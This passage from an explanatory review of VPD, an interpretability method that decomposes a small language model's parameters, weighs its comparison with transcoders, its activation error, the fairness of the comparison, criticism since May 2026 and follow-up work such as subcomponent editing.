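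The extra features in a larger transcoder could be split versions of a smaller one's features, or they could capture patterns that the smaller one missed. To distinguish these cases, the researchers compared the output directions in small and large decompositions, and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the small PLT, 57.0% of the features had more than one match in the large PLT. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of the subcomponents had more than one match in the largest run. The results were similar for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

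The 57.0% figure is good evidence that PLTs split features, but the 2.7% figure is harder to interpret. A subcomponent can have two matches only if the other run contains similar directions. Between VPD runs that differ only in their random seed, the best match for a writing direction has an average similarity of just 0.48. Many subcomponents probably have no match above 0.5, so a low rate of multiple matches would be likely whether or not VPD splits anything. One could correct for this by measuring what share of the subcomponents with at least one match have several.

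The constant number of live subcomponents is better evidence, because it does not depend on two runs finding the same directions. The researchers report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models with known mechanisms and a two-layer model trained on simple stories. This constancy shows that VPD does not split its subcomponents further when it has room for more, but not that it divided the model correctly. The number also depends on the strength of VPD's penalty on frequently used subcomponents, which is meant to break them up.

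### How well VPD matches hidden activations

Although VPD has no loss on hidden activations, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how closely its masked networks reproduce them. The mean squared error was 0.41 with random masks and 0.85 with the importances as masks. They also trained a version of VPD with an added loss on hidden activations, which lowered the error with random masks to 0.33.

The researchers conclude that VPD's other losses already bring the hidden activations close to what direct training achieves. An improvement of a fifth is modest, which suggests that adding this loss, as Cao and colleagues proposed, would not change the decomposition's activations much, though it might still change which subcomponents VPD finds.

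Comparing VPD's error of 0.41 with the results of activation methods requires knowing the variance of the activations, because those methods are measured by the fraction of variance they leave unexplained. If the variance were 4, an error of 0.41 would leave about 10% unexplained, similar to a good CLT. With a variance of 1, it would leave 41% unexplained, which is worse than any of the transcoders in earlier sections.

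Some of this error should also be harmless. In the pentagon network, when only input 1 is on, switching off the unimportant piece 2 of the second matrix causes a squared error of 0.21 before the ReLU, and a random mask causes 0.07 on average, but neither changes the output. Using importances as masks also switches unimportant subcomponents off completely, which may be why it causes a larger error in the language model. The researchers argue that a perfect match would require reproducing interference that doesn't contribute to the model's performance. That is a good reason not to aim for zero error, but it does not show how much of the 0.41 is interference.

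### How fair the comparison is

VPD's developers trained the transcoders themselves, as is normal for a paper that introduces a method. They had the expertise to do it well, since Bart Bussmann, who trained the transcoders, had helped develop BatchTopK. But they put more effort into VPD, revising it and tuning its settings throughout the project, while they used a single learning rate for all the transcoders.

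VPD also trained on 13.1 billion tokens over 400,000 steps, about 26 times the 500 million tokens used for each transcoder. The difference would not matter if small transcoders stop improving well before 500 million tokens, which they may, but a few longer transcoder runs would have settled this.

The sparsity counts do not measure how much computation VPD takes. Training the network that predicts the importances took about twice as much computation as training the language model itself, estimated roughly by multiplying parameters by training tokens. This estimate excludes the repeated passes through the masked model. VPD would have to become much more efficient before anyone could use it on a large commercial model.

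Stronger activation-based baselines exist. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding a linear path around a transcoder gives a better trade-off between interpretability and loss. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield and colleagues replace an MLP with tens of thousands of specialised linear layers, only a few of which are active at a time. They report a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders in models of up to three billion parameters. Either method might have reduced or reversed VPD's lead under standard training.

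The comparison understates VPD's scope because it covers only the MLPs. VPD also decomposes the attention layers, where transcoders have no established counterpart. In layer 1, for example, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together direct attention to the preceding few tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing the pair's contribution eliminates most of the attention to recent tokens in those heads.

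All these results come from one small model. Larger models contain more mechanisms and more layers in which errors can build up, and it is not obvious which approach this would hurt more.

### Criticism and further work since May 2026

In the forum discussion of the VPD paper, one reader worried that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most important for safety, such as those behind deception, might be active much of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues replied that VPD had found the attention pair described above, even though its two subcomponents are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They accepted that VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token. In less extreme cases, they said, separating the circuits should lower the training loss, but they did not know whether this would happen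 in practice.

A simple calculation mostly supports this reply. Suppose that two rank-one circuits are each needed on a random half of all tokens. If VPD separates them, an average token needs one subcomponent. If it finds two mixtures of the circuits, both mixtures are needed whenever either circuit is, so the average rises to 1.5. When each circuit is needed on 99% of tokens, the average is 1.98 if they are separated and almost exactly 2 if they are mixed, so there is very little incentive to separate them.

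The reply does not hold for circuits that write in the same direction, because VPD can merge them into one subcomponent. In the example with two circuits, the merged subcomponent would be needed on 75% of tokens, reducing the average to 0.75. At the settings used for the language model, VPD's extra penalty on frequent subcomponents is too weak to outweigh this reduction. Common circuits that share a direction could therefore stay merged even if training worked perfectly.

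No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison with transcoders yet, and nobody appears to have published a VPD decomposition of a larger language model. Cao and colleagues came closest, applying VPD to one matrix from each of three larger models. In the forum post, VPD's developers called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They were more cautious in the paper, where they expected scaling up to require further improvements to the method.

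One outside project, the hackathon write-up *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, used the published decomposition to train only selected subcomponents of the same 67-million-parameter model. Results improved immediately when its author switched to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The author presents the work as an exploratory case study and a sanity check. Because it reuses the original decomposition, it does not show that VPD would work as well on another model.

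Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit of the emoticon subcomponent with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. LoRA with 947 training examples caused fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, it caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They conclude that editing subcomponents shows promise when labelled examples are scarce or when people need to understand the edit.
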